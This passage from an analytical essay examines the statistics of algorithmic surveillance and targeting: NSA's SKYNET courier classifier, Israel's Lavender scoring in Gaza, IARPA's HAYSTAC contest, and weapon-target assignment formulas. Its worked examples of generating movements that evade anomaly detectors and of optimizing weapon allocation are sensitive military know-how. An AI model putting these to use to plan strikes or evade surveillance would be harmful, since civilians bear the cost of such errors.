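None of these scores is the probability that someone is a militant. To estimate that, staff would need the score's likelihood ratio, which is how likely a militant is to get that score divided by how likely a non-militant is to get it. If militants and mechanics are equally likely to spend an evening somewhere new, the mechanic's score of 6.0 doesn't change the odds that the mechanic is a militant.

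### Travelling together

Movements can also suggest who a person's associates are. In December 2013, Barton Gellman and Ashkan Soltani reported in The Washington Post that the NSA was collecting nearly five billion phone location records a day. They cited documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. A set of tools known as Co-Traveler searched the records for unknown associates of known targets. One tool looked for phones that had appeared on the network in the same places as a target's phone, within about an hour of it.

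Phones travelling along the same road tend to connect to the same towers, so matches at those towers are not independent evidence. Suppose the commander's phone connects to four towers along a road, and a stranger's phone has a 2 percent chance of matching it at each one. If the matches were independent, the chance of matching at all four would be 0.02^4, or about 1 in 6 million. But every passenger on a bus behind the commander's truck matches at all four. After the first two towers, the later matches mostly show that the bus stayed on the road. An analyst who treats all four as separate pieces of evidence repeats the mistake of counting one informer three times. Matches on different days, or on routes that few strangers share, are much better evidence.

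Civilian data shows that shared movement can reveal relationships. In *TraXion*, Hsu, Shahabi and colleagues (2026) used visit histories from location-sharing apps to predict which users were friends. In Tokyo, their model placed a true friend among its first ten suggestions 78 percent of the time. But such a method finds associates of every kind, so a commander's phone would lead to his children and neighbours as well as his fighters. Two phones that always travel together may also belong to the same person.

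### HAYSTAC

Researchers need location traces with labelled anomalies to test a detector, but real traces rarely have labels. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, designed its Hidden Activity Signal and Trajectory Anomaly Characterization (HAYSTAC) programme around this problem. The programme aims to model population movement around the globe and send alerts when "concerning anomalies emerge", according to *IARPA Kicks Off New Research Program to Detect Changes in Movement Patterns* (2023), a press release from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Somebody has to judge which anomalies are concerning, because location data can show only that a movement is unusual. Eight organisations won lead contracts, including Leidos, L3Harris and two Raytheon units.

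HAYSTAC, a 44-month programme, works as a contest. Some teams simulate a city full of artificial people who commute, shop and visit friends. Others insert particular movements and try to make them look normal, and a third group tries to find them. IARPA's *Finding a Needle with HAYSTAC* (2022) explains that the organisers can compare the methods because they know the right answers. IARPA's fact sheet *HAYSTAC* (2025) lists two final goals, to identify 80 percent of anomalous activity and to generate activity that is only 10 percent detectable. If the generating teams reached the 10 percent goal against the best detectors, those detectors could not find 80 percent of the same movements.

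Bavikadi and colleagues, who built one of the generators, report an independent government test. The testers inserted 113 of the team's trajectories into new simulated data from four environments, and nine detectors searched for them. In most cases the detectors found less than 40 percent of them, which was the government's standard for the generators in that trial. Detectors from teams that had also built simulators appeared to have an advantage, so some may have learned the quirks of a simulator instead of human habits. Several detectors picked out odd points along a route but failed to identify the person as anomalous. Bavikadi and colleagues think this is because their software planned only the main stops and a cruder procedure filled in the path between them.

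HAYSTAC also measures false alarms, but the fact sheet sets no target for them. A target would matter because even a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alerts when anomalies are rare. The benchmark NUMOSIM-LA contains 200,000 simulated Los Angeles residents, 381 of whom behave anomalously. A detector that found 80 percent of the anomalous residents and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the others would produce 305 correct alerts and 1,996 false ones, a precision of 13 percent.

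### Results on simulated cities

Researchers mostly report AUROC and average precision. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random anomalous person above a random normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. Average precision is closer to what an officer with a list needs to know. It is the mean of the precision values at each rank where a real anomaly appears, and guessing gives roughly the base rate.

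A detector can score well on AUROC and still produce a poor list. Xie and colleagues tested theirs on 6,000 people from NUMOSIM-LA, of whom about 11 would be anomalous at the benchmark's usual rate. The AUROC was 0.775, but average precision was only 0.0096. They attribute this mainly to people whose routines had changed but whom the benchmark does not count as anomalous. An intelligence service would face the same difficulty, since people change jobs and fall ill.

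Newer detectors do far better. On NUMOSIM-LA, Hsu and colleagues reached an average precision of 0.58 for people and 0.20 for single visits, compared with 0.15 and 0.08 for the best earlier method in their comparison. Their best F1 score for people, which combines precision and detection rate, was 0.65. A detector would get that score if, for example, it found 65 percent of the anomalous people and 65 percent of the people it flagged were anomalous.

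Rahman, Gudavalli and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperspectral Trajectory Image for Multi-Month Trajectory Anomaly Detection*, arrange each person's movements as an image, with a row for each day and a column for each time of day, so that a missed morning commute shows up as a break in a column. They report the area under the precision-recall curve, which is nearly the same as average precision:

| Simulated data | People | Share anomalous | Result for people | Result for time slots |
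|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, stays | about 80,000 | 0.47% | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Tokyo, stays | about 80,000 | 0.57% | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| Atlanta, stays | 3,000 | 5.0% | 0.71 | not available |
| Tokyo, full GPS | about 18,000 | 46.4% | 1.00 | 0.84 |

The perfect score in the last row is less impressive than the results for stays in Los Angeles and Tokyo. Nearly half the people in the last row's data were anomalous, so guessing would have scored about 0.46, while fewer than 1 person in 100 was anomalous in the Los Angeles and Tokyo data. But Rahman and colleagues trained their detector on labelled anomalies from the same benchmarks. Hsu and colleagues used no such labels, but matched part of the training to each benchmark's type of anomaly. An army looking for a new tactic would have no labelled examples of it and would not know what type of anomaly to train for. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge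 the limits of synthetic anomalies and do not claim that the predictions alone are suitable for consequential decisions about individuals.

Simulated people may also be too simple. *TrajGenAgent* (2026) warns that generated movement can match real statistics overall while individual people behave implausibly. Azarijoo and colleagues tested their detector on simulated and real data, each time replacing one of a person's days with a day from elsewhere. Its AUROC was 0.79 to 0.89 on simulated Los Angeles data and 0.59 to 0.71 on real Beijing traces, where average precision was at most 0.12. The Beijing data covered only 70 people and had many gaps, so poor records may explain part of the drop, but records from a war zone are unlikely to be better.

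### When war changes everyone's routine

All these tests use cities at peace, and the anomalies in them are not hostile acts. *Urban Anomalies* (Amiri, Kong and Züfle, 2024) provides the simulated data for Atlanta and Berlin, in which the anomalous people eat more often, skip work or choose different places for their leisure. Finding these people shows that a system can detect a change of habit. It does not show that the system can find a militant, because militants may keep regular habits and civilians often have good reasons to change theirs.

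War gives nearly everyone such reasons at once. Suppose shelling drives the mechanic and his neighbours to a town 30 kilometres away. On his first day there, his daytime and evening stays are both new, so the day scores 12.0, nearly twice the score for the day he visited the compound. His neighbours get similar scores. The software will flag a whole district if staff keep the old threshold, but if they raise it until the list is manageable, they will miss the evening at the compound.

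Staff could retrain the model on wartime movement, but that takes weeks of data, and the front may move again before then. They could also compare each person with others in the same place at the same time, as Hsu and colleagues' model can. This helps when a whole district moves together, but much less when families scatter. Using a model of normal life from somewhere else is risky even in peacetime. When Azarijoo and colleagues applied the typical days from the American survey to the Beijing traces, the AUROC for detecting a swap between a person's own weekday and weekend routines was 0.465, slightly worse than guessing.

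Other effects of war also create false signals. A checkpoint holds strangers together long enough for software to record a shared stay. During a power cut, phones across a neighbourhood drop off the network, and people gather wherever there is a generator to charge them. A search for co-travellers could then link a militant to everyone waiting to charge a phone. Frightened civilians avoid main roads, travel in groups and leave their phones off, which an analyst may mistake for evasion.

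IARPA's 2022 article treats changes in daily movement caused by attacks, damaged roads and unrest as useful information. It gives the example of a disaster, which most people flee while first responders move in. A sudden shift across thousands of phones can show that something has happened in a district, and could help direct aid there. Judging one person from the same data is much harder. An ambulance driver heading towards an explosion is moving against the crowd and departing from his own routine. Ordinary errands can also be misread, as in Kabul in 2021, when an American drone crew mistook an aid worker's errands for preparations for an attack. A fighter who leaves with displaced families has one of the most ordinary traces that day because he is moving with the crowd.

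## Scoring people by resemblance to known members

An intelligence service that already knows some members of a militant group can look for the others even if their habits never change. It gathers the known members' phone records, trains software to pick out what those records have in common, and scores everyone else by how closely their records match. The NSA tried this in Pakistan with SKYNET, and Israeli intelligence officers have described a similar system in Gaza called Lavender.

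### SKYNET's search for couriers

The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces leaked slides, dated 5 June 2012, in which NSA analysts presented the method. The analysts already knew the phones of seven couriers who served al-Qaeda's senior leaders, and they wanted to find out whether phone metadata alone would turn up other couriers who "behave similarly". They scanned every selector seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan and Afghanistan, about 55 million, rather than tracing calls outward from the known numbers.

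The analysts computed 80 features for each selector. These are numbers that summarise how someone uses a phone and where it goes. One feature counted the different network cells a phone had connected to, and by this measure couriers travelled more often than typical Pakistani phone users. According to Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*, the pattern could also include swapping handsets very often, or receiving calls but never making them.

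The first classifier averaged the features of the known couriers and scored every other phone by its closeness to that average. Early experiments looked promising, with miss and false alarm rates both between 10 and 20 percent at the threshold where the two were equal. Performance was much worse when the analysts compared the couriers only with phones that had stayed in the region, leaving out those of the United States and its closest intelligence partners. Foreigners' phones are probably easy to tell from a courier's, which would have inflated the earlier results.

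The analysts then switched to a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree is built from a different random portion of the data and sorts phones through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a phone used more than 40 cells in a month. A phone's score is the share of trees that class it as a courier's.

To test the forest, they trained it on six of the seven couriers and scored the seventh, repeating this for each courier in turn. For comparison, they used 100,000 random Pakistani selectors, which they assumed were all innocent. When the threshold was set to miss half of the couriers, the false alarm rate was 0.18 percent, or 180 of the 100,000 selectors.

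Seven examples are very few, so the analysts looked for more. They searched the agency's internal reports for the word "courier", removed numbers that did not belong to mobile phones, and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. A forest trained on these as well had a false alarm rate of 0.008 percent, or 8 in 100,000. A copy of the slides held by the ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, gives the results more legibly:

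| Training examples | Classifier | False alarm rate when half are missed | Already under surveillance, top 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random choice | 50% | 0.64 (expected) |
| Seven couriers | Average of all features | 20% | not given |
| Seven couriers | Random forest | 0.18% | 5 |
| Seven couriers and numbers from reports | Random forest | 0.008% | 21 |

The extra examples made one measure worse. The average of 1 divided by each held-out courier's rank fell from 1/9.9 to 1/14, so the couriers nearest the top of the list probably ranked slightly lower than before.

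### How many flagged phones would belong to couriers

The formula for precision uses the number of couriers and the two error rates:

precision = [couriers × (1 − miss rate)] / [couriers × (1 − miss rate) + others × false alarm rate]

The analysts gave no estimate of how many couriers there were in Pakistan, so this calculation assumes 1,000. At a 50 percent miss rate, the forest would flag 500 of them. A false alarm rate of 0.008 percent, applied to 55 million selectors, would add about 4,400 others. About 10 percent of the 4,900 phones on the list would belong to couriers.

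| Assumed couriers | False alarm rate | Couriers flagged | Others flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.008% | 500 | 4,400 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.008% | 50 | 4,400 | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.18% | 500 | 99,000 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 0.18% | 50 | 99,000 | 0.05% |

Bayes' rule gives the same answer. A courier has a 50 percent chance of being flagged and anyone else has a 0.008 percent chance, so the likelihood ratio of a flag is 0.5 / 0.00008, or 6,250, compared with 4 for the informer's report about the walled compound. But the initial odds that a random phone belongs to a courier are about 1 to 55,000. Multiplying them by 6,250 raises them only to about 1 to 9, the same as the odds on the compound before any reports.

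With 1,000 couriers in the country, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0009 percent, or 1 in 110,000, for half of the flagged phones to belong to couriers. A test on 100,000 random phones is too small to measure a rate that low, since it would produce less than one false alarm on average.

The measured rates are also imprecise because they come from small counts. The 0.008 percent represents eight phones, and another random sample might easily have produced five or twelve, which would mean 2,750 or 6,600 false alarms across the country. The miss rate is even less precise, since it comes from only seven couriers. If the forest found four of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true share it would find runs from about 18 to 90 percent.

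In practice, the analysts looked at the highest scorers, where precision may well have been better than at the threshold. The NSA was already monitoring 21 of the top 500, about 33 times as many as expected by chance. The analysts wrote in their summary that this was "hopefully" indicative that they were on the right track.

Finding monitored phones in the top 500 is weaker evidence than it seems, because being under surveillance does not make someone a courier. The chance figure of 0.64 in 500 means the agency was monitoring roughly one active Pakistani phone in 780. If that rate held for all 55 million, it was monitoring about 70,000. The count of monitored phones in the top 500 also rose from 5 to 21 only after the analysts added phone numbers from the agency's reports to the training data. The agency was probably monitoring many of those phones already. Unless the analysts removed them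 before counting, some of the 21 may be phones they had used to train the forest.

### The Al Jazeera journalist

One slide shows the highest-scoring selector among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore. The analysts labelled it "PROB AHMED ZAIDAN", meaning it probably belonged to Ahmed Zaidan. They listed his number from a government database of suspected terrorists and described him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood who worked for Al Jazeera.

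Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, a Syrian who later sued the US government, was the network's longtime bureau chief in Islamabad. He had reported on the Taliban and al-Qaeda throughout his career, according to The Intercept's article on the slides, quoted in emptywheel's *The Problem with Unidentified Drone Victims*. A reporter covering these groups has to travel to where militants are and meet their couriers. His phone may therefore have behaved much like a courier's, and the forest had no feature that could distinguish a courier carrying a message from a reporter asking for an interview.

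The government's records listed him as a member of al-Qaeda, so looking him up would not have corrected the mistake. If officials had put him on the watch list because of his contacts with militants, then his work as a journalist explains both the entry and the score. In that case the entry would not independently confirm the score, though an analyst might have thought it did.

### Was it a kill list?

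Ars Technica brought the slides to wide attention in February 2016 with an article that criticised the statistics and linked the programme to drone strikes. Its main expert was Patrick Ball, research director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) quotes Ball's objections that there were very few known terrorists to learn from and that the NSA's measure of success was worthless if it used the same records for training and testing.

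The second objection does not apply to the couriers, because the analysts held each one out of training before scoring them. It may apply to the 100,000 random phones, because the slides don't make clear whether the phones used to measure false alarms were also used in training as examples of innocent people. If they were, the forest would tend to give them low scores. The actual false alarm rates would then be higher than 0.18 and 0.008 percent, and every precision in the table above would be too high.

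Ball was milder in his comments to SC Magazine, saying that random forests are a good algorithm but that the training data was insufficient and unrepresentative. The seven couriers were the ones American intelligence had found, and couriers who travelled less or used phones more carefully may look quite different. The additional phone numbers are more obviously unrepresentative, since analysts kept them partly because of their travel patterns. Using them would train the forest to find phones whose travel analysts already considered interesting.

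Martin Robbins of The Guardian responded to Ars Technica on a different point, whether anyone had used the scores to choose targets. In what appears to be the same column, reposted on cur.at, the writer found "zero evidence" that the output had ever produced a kill list. The NSA was looking for couriers because they could lead it to more important people, as one had led it to Osama bin Laden, and "you don't blow up your leads". Popular Science points out that American drones had killed 3,994 people in Pakistan since 2004, far fewer than the 99,000 false alarms at the higher rate, so the government was clearly not attacking everyone the software flagged.

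This reply seems right about the kill list, because the slides describe an experiment with preliminary results and none mentions a strike. A list that is 10 percent couriers would be a very good source of leads, since an agency can investigate 4,900 phones and drop the ones that prove uninteresting, but it would be indefensible as a basis for killing people.

The argument about leads is weaker, because a courier is useful to his pursuers only until he leads them to someone. Bin Laden's courier died in the raid on bin Laden's house. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* calls it unlikely that such programmes selected targets on their own, and says their results were probably one of several kinds of intelligence reaching analysts and commanders. A high score could then lead to surveillance, a file and finally a nomination, by which time an officer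 may see only the words "suspected courier". No public document shows whether this happened to anyone SKYNET flagged.

### How Lavender scored people in Gaza

Public knowledge of Lavender comes mainly from Abraham's (2024) investigation for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that they had been directly involved in using AI to generate targets during the war in Gaza. Their account mostly covers the first weeks of the war.

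In earlier wars, they said, the army attacked militants in their homes only if they were senior. An officer had to check the evidence that the man was a senior member of Hamas's military wing and find out where he lived and when he was home. This was manageable for a few dozen people. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the army made every member of the military wing a target, regardless of rank. That meant tens of thousands of people. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that Israel did not know who the junior members were because it had not routinely tracked them.

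Lavender gave nearly all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely each was to be active in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Engineers trained it on data about known operatives, and it searched the rest of the population for the same characteristics. Nobody has published the list. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, recommends building a very similar "target machine". The characteristics it gives as examples include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses often. If Lavender used anything like them, the war itself would have raised people's scores, because people who flee a bombardment change addresses and, according to one of the intelligence sources, Palestinians change phones all the time in war.

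Human Rights Watch analysed the system in September 2024, drawing on a February 2023 presentation in which the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200 described a tool "for finding new terrorists". It concluded that the tool used positive-unlabelled learning, which trains software on a group of known members and a much larger group of people whose status is unknown. SKYNET's analysts were in the same position, but they could treat their unlabelled phones as innocent without much harm. With 1,000 couriers among 55 million selectors, a random sample of 100,000 would include only about two. In Gaza, where there were tens of thousands of militants, a random sample of 100,000 residents would include more than a thousand.

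There is a standard correction for this. If the labelled members are a random sample of all members, then:

P(member | record) = P(labelled | record) / P(labelled | member)

Suppose Israeli intelligence had labelled one member in five, and 10 percent of the people with a certain pattern of calls and movements carried the label. The chance that someone with this pattern is a member would then be 10 / 20, or 50 percent. But if intelligence officers had watched people with this pattern especially closely, and had already labelled half of the members among them, the software would still give 50 percent when the correct figure was 10 / 50, or 20 percent.

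The mathematics works when the labelled examples are representative of all members, so Human Rights Watch describes it too harshly in saying that the technique relies largely on unsubstantiated guesswork. But that assumption probably didn't hold in Gaza. If Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives, its labelled examples must have been mostly senior or otherwise prominent ones, while most of the people Lavender marked were junior.

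### The moving threshold

The Unit 8200 officer told the 2023 audience, "We rank the results and determine the threshold", and stressed that people made the final decisions. According to B., the threshold in Gaza changed with the demand for targets: "In a day without targets [...] we attacked at a lower threshold."

The demand for more targets came from the top of the government. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, retells an account in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. When the chief of staff reported that the army had struck 1,500 targets, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000. The chief of staff answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets.

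B. said that Lavender marked 37,000 people as potential targets at its peak. The number changed all the time, B. said, depending on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is", though it is often repeated as if it were an estimate of the size of Hamas. When officers defined an operative more broadly, the list filled with police officers and civil defence workers, who run Gaza's rescue services.

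### The reported 10 percent error

Abraham's sources said the army first used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and judged that about 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then gave officers general approval to adopt the list. For junior militants, the remaining check was whether the target was a man, which took B. about 20 seconds.

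Because the staff sampled only people whom the software had marked, their 90 percent is an estimate of precision. If it held for all 37,000, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. That is a false alarm rate of roughly 0.16 percent among Gaza's other residents, close to SKYNET's 0.18 percent. But if Pakistan had 1,000 couriers, only about one phone in 200 on SKYNET's list would have belonged to one. Lavender's precision is much higher mostly because the base rate was higher. By these figures, at least one resident of Gaza in 70 was affiliated with Hamas, compared with one selector in 55,000 that would have been a courier's.

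An accuracy check made at one threshold does not apply to a lower one. Suppose, for illustration, that the staff drew their sample when Lavender had marked 20,000 people, 18,000 of them correctly. Officers then lower the threshold and add 17,000 people with weaker scores, of whom 60 percent are militants. The list now has 37,000 names, and 8,800 of them are wrong. Its precision has fallen from 90 percent to 76 percent, but officers who remember the check will still assume 90. Abraham's sources did not specify the threshold at which the staff drew their sample.

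Some of the officers defended the error rate. B. trusted "a statistical mechanism" more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another source thought a junior militant was not worth an intelligence officer's time, and accepted that the army would sometimes attack the wrong person. B.'s point deserves an answer, because neither the army nor its critics have given an error rate for the older method, and careful analysts can be certain and wrong, as they were in Takhar. But the older method produced only a few dozen names. If a fifth of 50 were wrong, that would be 10 people, compared with 3,700 with the statistical one.

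### The army's denial and the evidence since

The Guardian published the officers' testimony alongside +972. In a statement to the newspaper, the IDF, Israel's armed forces, denied using AI to identify militants or to "predict whether a person is a terrorist". It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and it denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

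The first part of the denial is hard to reconcile with the 2023 presentation, in which an Israeli officer described, on the record, a tool that rated people by their resemblance to known militants. The officer said the army first used it in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or another tool built on the same technology. The army might answer that a rating is not an identification until an analyst accepts it. The dispute would then be about what analysts did with the ratings, for which the army cites its directives while the officers describe their own practice.

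Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, argues that both sides may be telling the truth, with the army describing how the software was meant to work and the officers describing how they used it under pressure. As support, Elliott cites the pace of the early bombing, 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours. But Abraham's sources say the army approved Lavender's list after those strikes, so the pace is evidence of general haste, not of how officers used Lavender. In a reply to Elliott, Cox, a former military lawyer, objected to any reliance on unnamed sources and thought it just as reasonable to believe that the army had used technology to comply with the law and improve its targeting. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* held that nobody could fully judge the claims without access to the systems.

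Much of what has been published since repeats the same testimony. Fortune (2024) and the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* both base their accounts of Lavender on Abraham's investigation, so neither independently confirms it. The same is largely true of a June 2026 research paper by Taylor Kate Woodcock, an international lawyer, and Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, Woodcock and Rehak (2026) explain the scoring as positive-unlabelled learning and credit journalists for what they know of the data behind it.

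Abraham and Rachel Szor's documentary *NAZA*, which opened in Venice in September 2026, adds more witnesses. It draws on 24 anonymous Israeli military and intelligence personnel, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). With that many insiders, it is much less likely that a few disgruntled officers invented the story. But the film also uses earlier reporting, some of its witnesses may be the officers interviewed for the 2024 article, and Abraham worked on both investigations. Neither the film nor the article settles how accurate Lavender was. The only known measurement is the army's own check, which is public only through the officers' accounts.

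### What counts as a member

An outsider with the full records of that check would still need to know what the staff had counted as correct. Under the rule that the IDF cites, members of an organised armed group such as Hamas's military wing are lawful targets, as are people taking a direct part in hostilities. Hamas was also Gaza's government, with ministries, police and a civil defence service. Abraham's article describes the 90 percent in one place as accuracy about affiliation with Hamas, which could include government employees, and in another as accuracy about membership of its military wing.

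An invented sample of 300 marked people shows how much depends on the definition:

| Who they were | Number | Correct if "member" means anyone affiliated with Hamas | Correct if "member" means the military wing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters and commanders | 210 | 210 | 210 |
| Police, civil defence and ministry staff | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| People with no link to Hamas | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Precision | | 90% | 70% |

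The broad definition gives 3,700 mistakes among 37,000 people, and the narrow one gives 11,100. Checking more people would not remove this difference, because the choice of definition moves the result by 20 points. Chance variation in a sample of 300 moves a result of 90 percent by only three or four points either way.

The same vagueness apparently affected the training data. A source who had worked with the data science team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. A rescue worker gets calls at all hours, drives towards explosions and talks to officials in the Hamas government. Software trained on such people as examples of militants will give high scores to others with similar communications and movements, including some who have never worked for Hamas. If the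 staff who check the output use the same loose definition, they will count many of these results as correct.

One source who criticised Lavender's inaccuracy called the boundary of membership vague, and asked whether someone who helps Hamas without a salary, or who has left it, counts as an operative. Lavender also marked relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. Emelie Andersin argues in her Lieber Institute article that widening the category in this way undermines the legal duty to distinguish fighters from civilians. Human Rights Watch adds that Israel has banned Palestinian human rights organisations in the West Bank as terrorist groups. It does not claim that Lavender used such labels, but warns that definitions this broad would increase the risk to civilians if it did.

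### Counting the dead as fighters

Staff could in principle use the results of strikes to correct bad labels. They would establish who had died, compare this with the score, and add the corrections to the training data. RUSI found no indication that the Israeli army did this, and noted +972's report that the army had stopped doing damage assessments for strikes on junior militants. Without these assessments, errors in the original labels stay in the system, and the system becomes less accurate as people's habits change.

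Recording the dead automatically as fighters would do more damage than keeping no record. Suppose the army attacks 1,000 marked men, 900 of whom are militants, and records all 1,000 as militants killed. Its files would then show a precision of 100 percent instead of 90. If engineers used those files to retrain the software, they would add 100 civilians to its examples of militants. These would be the civilians who most resembled militants, such as policemen, rescue workers and militants' brothers, so other men like them would then score higher. There is no evidence that anyone retrained Lavender in this way.

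However, Israeli military officials reportedly accepted in January 2026 that about 70,000 people had died in Gaza, and Ben Daniel reports that the army's deputy chief of staff described all of them as "terrorists". Andersin cites United Nations figures from an earlier count, in which more than 18,000 of the 64,656 dead were children. The deputy chief's remark doesn't establish how the army records deaths, but if it recorded everyone it killed as a terrorist, its records could never reveal a false alarm among them.

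Just Security notes that in American records of drone strikes, officials classed the vast majority of the people killed as "unknown". That label would not train software to treat a civilian as a militant, but it also makes it impossible to work out how often the original identifications were right.

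## Ranking targets and choosing the best one

Scores such as Lavender's rank people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. A commander with more candidate targets than aircraft must also decide which to attack first, and the order depends on what staff mean by "best".

### What "best" can mean

The U.S. Army's targeting manual, *FM 3-60* (2023), bases a target's importance on how much attacking it could contribute to the commander's objectives. A bridge may matter a great deal on the day an enemy column has to cross it and hardly at all a day later. Staff may also consider how sure they are of the target's identity, how easily they can reach it, which weapons are available, how long the opportunity will last, and how many civilians the attack would probably kill.

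These criteria often conflict. The militant commander in the invented case is valuable, but staff aren't sure he is in the truck, and the truck may reach a crowded town in half an hour. A fuel depot is less valuable, but staff are sure what it is, and it will still be there next week. An officer who sees only the ranked list can't tell which criterion put the truck above the depot.

American army staffs assess some of these criteria separately. They record military value in a high-payoff target list, which ranks the targets whose loss would most help the commander's plan succeed. For a river crossing, the list might put enemy artillery first and radars second. Target selection standards set other conditions, such as how accurate the location must be and how recent the sighting. If a sighting fails these standards, staff treat it as a sign that a target may be nearby and do not attack, however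 high that type of target is on the list.

The manual also limits individual targets to people who do something unique or critical for the enemy. Staff should count common soldiers as part of their unit. In October 2023, the Israeli army dropped a comparable limit on attacks on homes.

Expected civilian harm can limit which targets are eligible instead of affecting their ranking. In +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, an Israeli source said a directive called "Collateral Damage 5" let staff attack any target whose file predicted five or fewer civilian deaths. Officer B. told Abraham that the limit for a suspected junior militant was 15 in the first week of the war, then fell to five, then rose again. Raising such a limit makes many more files eligible without new intelligence about the people in them. In *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, the IDF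 (2024) denies working this way, saying its procedures require an individual assessment of every strike and do not permit strikes by category.

### Matching weapons to targets

Once staff have given each target a value, software can work out which weapons to fire at which targets. Mathematicians call this the weapon-target assignment problem. In the version given by *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026), the aim is to maximise the expected damage:

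maximise Σ over i of a(i) × [1 − Π over j of (1 − p(i,j))^x(i,j)]

subject to Σ over i of x(i,j) ≤ D(j) for every j

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| i | A target |
| j | A type of weapon |
| a(i) | The value of target i |
| p(i,j) | The probability that one weapon of type j hits target i |
| x(i,j) | The number of weapons of type j fired at target i (a whole number, 0 or more) |
| D(j) | The number of weapons of type j available |
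| Σ, Π | Add up, multiply together |

The product is the probability that every weapon misses the target, so the term in square brackets is the probability that at least one hits. Suppose staff have three identical missiles, each with a 70 percent chance of hitting, and two targets: a radar worth 100 and a depot worth 60.

| Missiles at radar | Missiles at depot | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 97.3 |
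| 2 | 1 | 133.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 124.6 |
| 0 | 3 | 58.4 |

Firing all three missiles at the radar, the most valuable target, is a poor choice because the third adds only 6.3 points there but would add 42 at the depot. With three missiles, anyone can check every option, but larger problems take much longer to solve. *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems* (2026) minimises the expected value of the targets that survive. It reports a solving time of several tens of minutes or more for 200 weapons and 200 targets, and reformulates the problem to make it easier to solve.

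The formula assumes that the weapons hit or miss independently, which gives two missiles a 91 percent chance of hitting the radar at least once. But if both use the same wrong coordinates, both will miss, and a third would not help.

The formula also takes each target's value as given. If the file lists a school as a barracks, the formula counts destroying the school as military damage. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models* adds the cost of the weapons as a second objective, so planners can see how much extra damage a more expensive attack would do. The basic formula has no term for expected civilian deaths, but planners could add them as another objective.

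### Testing identity before ranking

Staff could try to account for uncertainty about a target's identity by multiplying the target's value by the probability that they have identified him correctly. Suppose one man has a value of 100 and staff are 40 percent sure of his identity, while another has a value of 30 and they are 95 percent sure. The products are 40 and 28.5, so the man they are less sure of ranks first. If staff attacked ten targets like him, they would hit the wrong person six times on average.

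Multiplying in this way treats killing the wrong person as worth zero, the same as not firing. Staff could subtract a penalty instead. The two targets are then equal when:

0.40 × 100 − 0.60 × penalty = 0.95 × 30 − 0.05 × penalty

This gives a penalty of about 21, and any higher figure puts the well-identified man first. But somebody has to choose the penalty, and a valuable enough target will outweigh it. With a penalty of 100, a man worth 210 would return to the top of the list even though his identity is still only 40 percent certain.

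Testing identity before ranking anyone is safer. If the minimum confidence in identity were 90 percent, the first man would be off the list whatever his value, and staff could keep watching him until they knew more. They would rank only the candidates who passed. A minimum for location would work the same way. B. told Abraham that soon after 7 October the army "took down four buildings when they knew the target was in one of them". If the target was equally likely to be in each building, the army attacked each one on a 25 percent chance that he was inside.

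A minimum confidence level does not prevent mistakes made with high confidence. The officers responsible for the Takhar strike were certain of the target's identity, so he would have passed any threshold. Staff who want a strike may also be tempted to raise an estimate from 88 percent to 90.

### The optimizer's curse

Even if staff have identified every target correctly, the top-ranked one will usually be worth less than they think. Their estimates of value contain errors, and a target is more likely to reach the top if its error is in its favour. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. In their simplest example, reproduced on the Effective Altruism Forum page *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all truly worth zero. Each estimate is correct on average, with a random error whose standard deviation (its typical size) is 1. The highest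 of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who picks that option should expect it to be worth 0.85 less than estimated.

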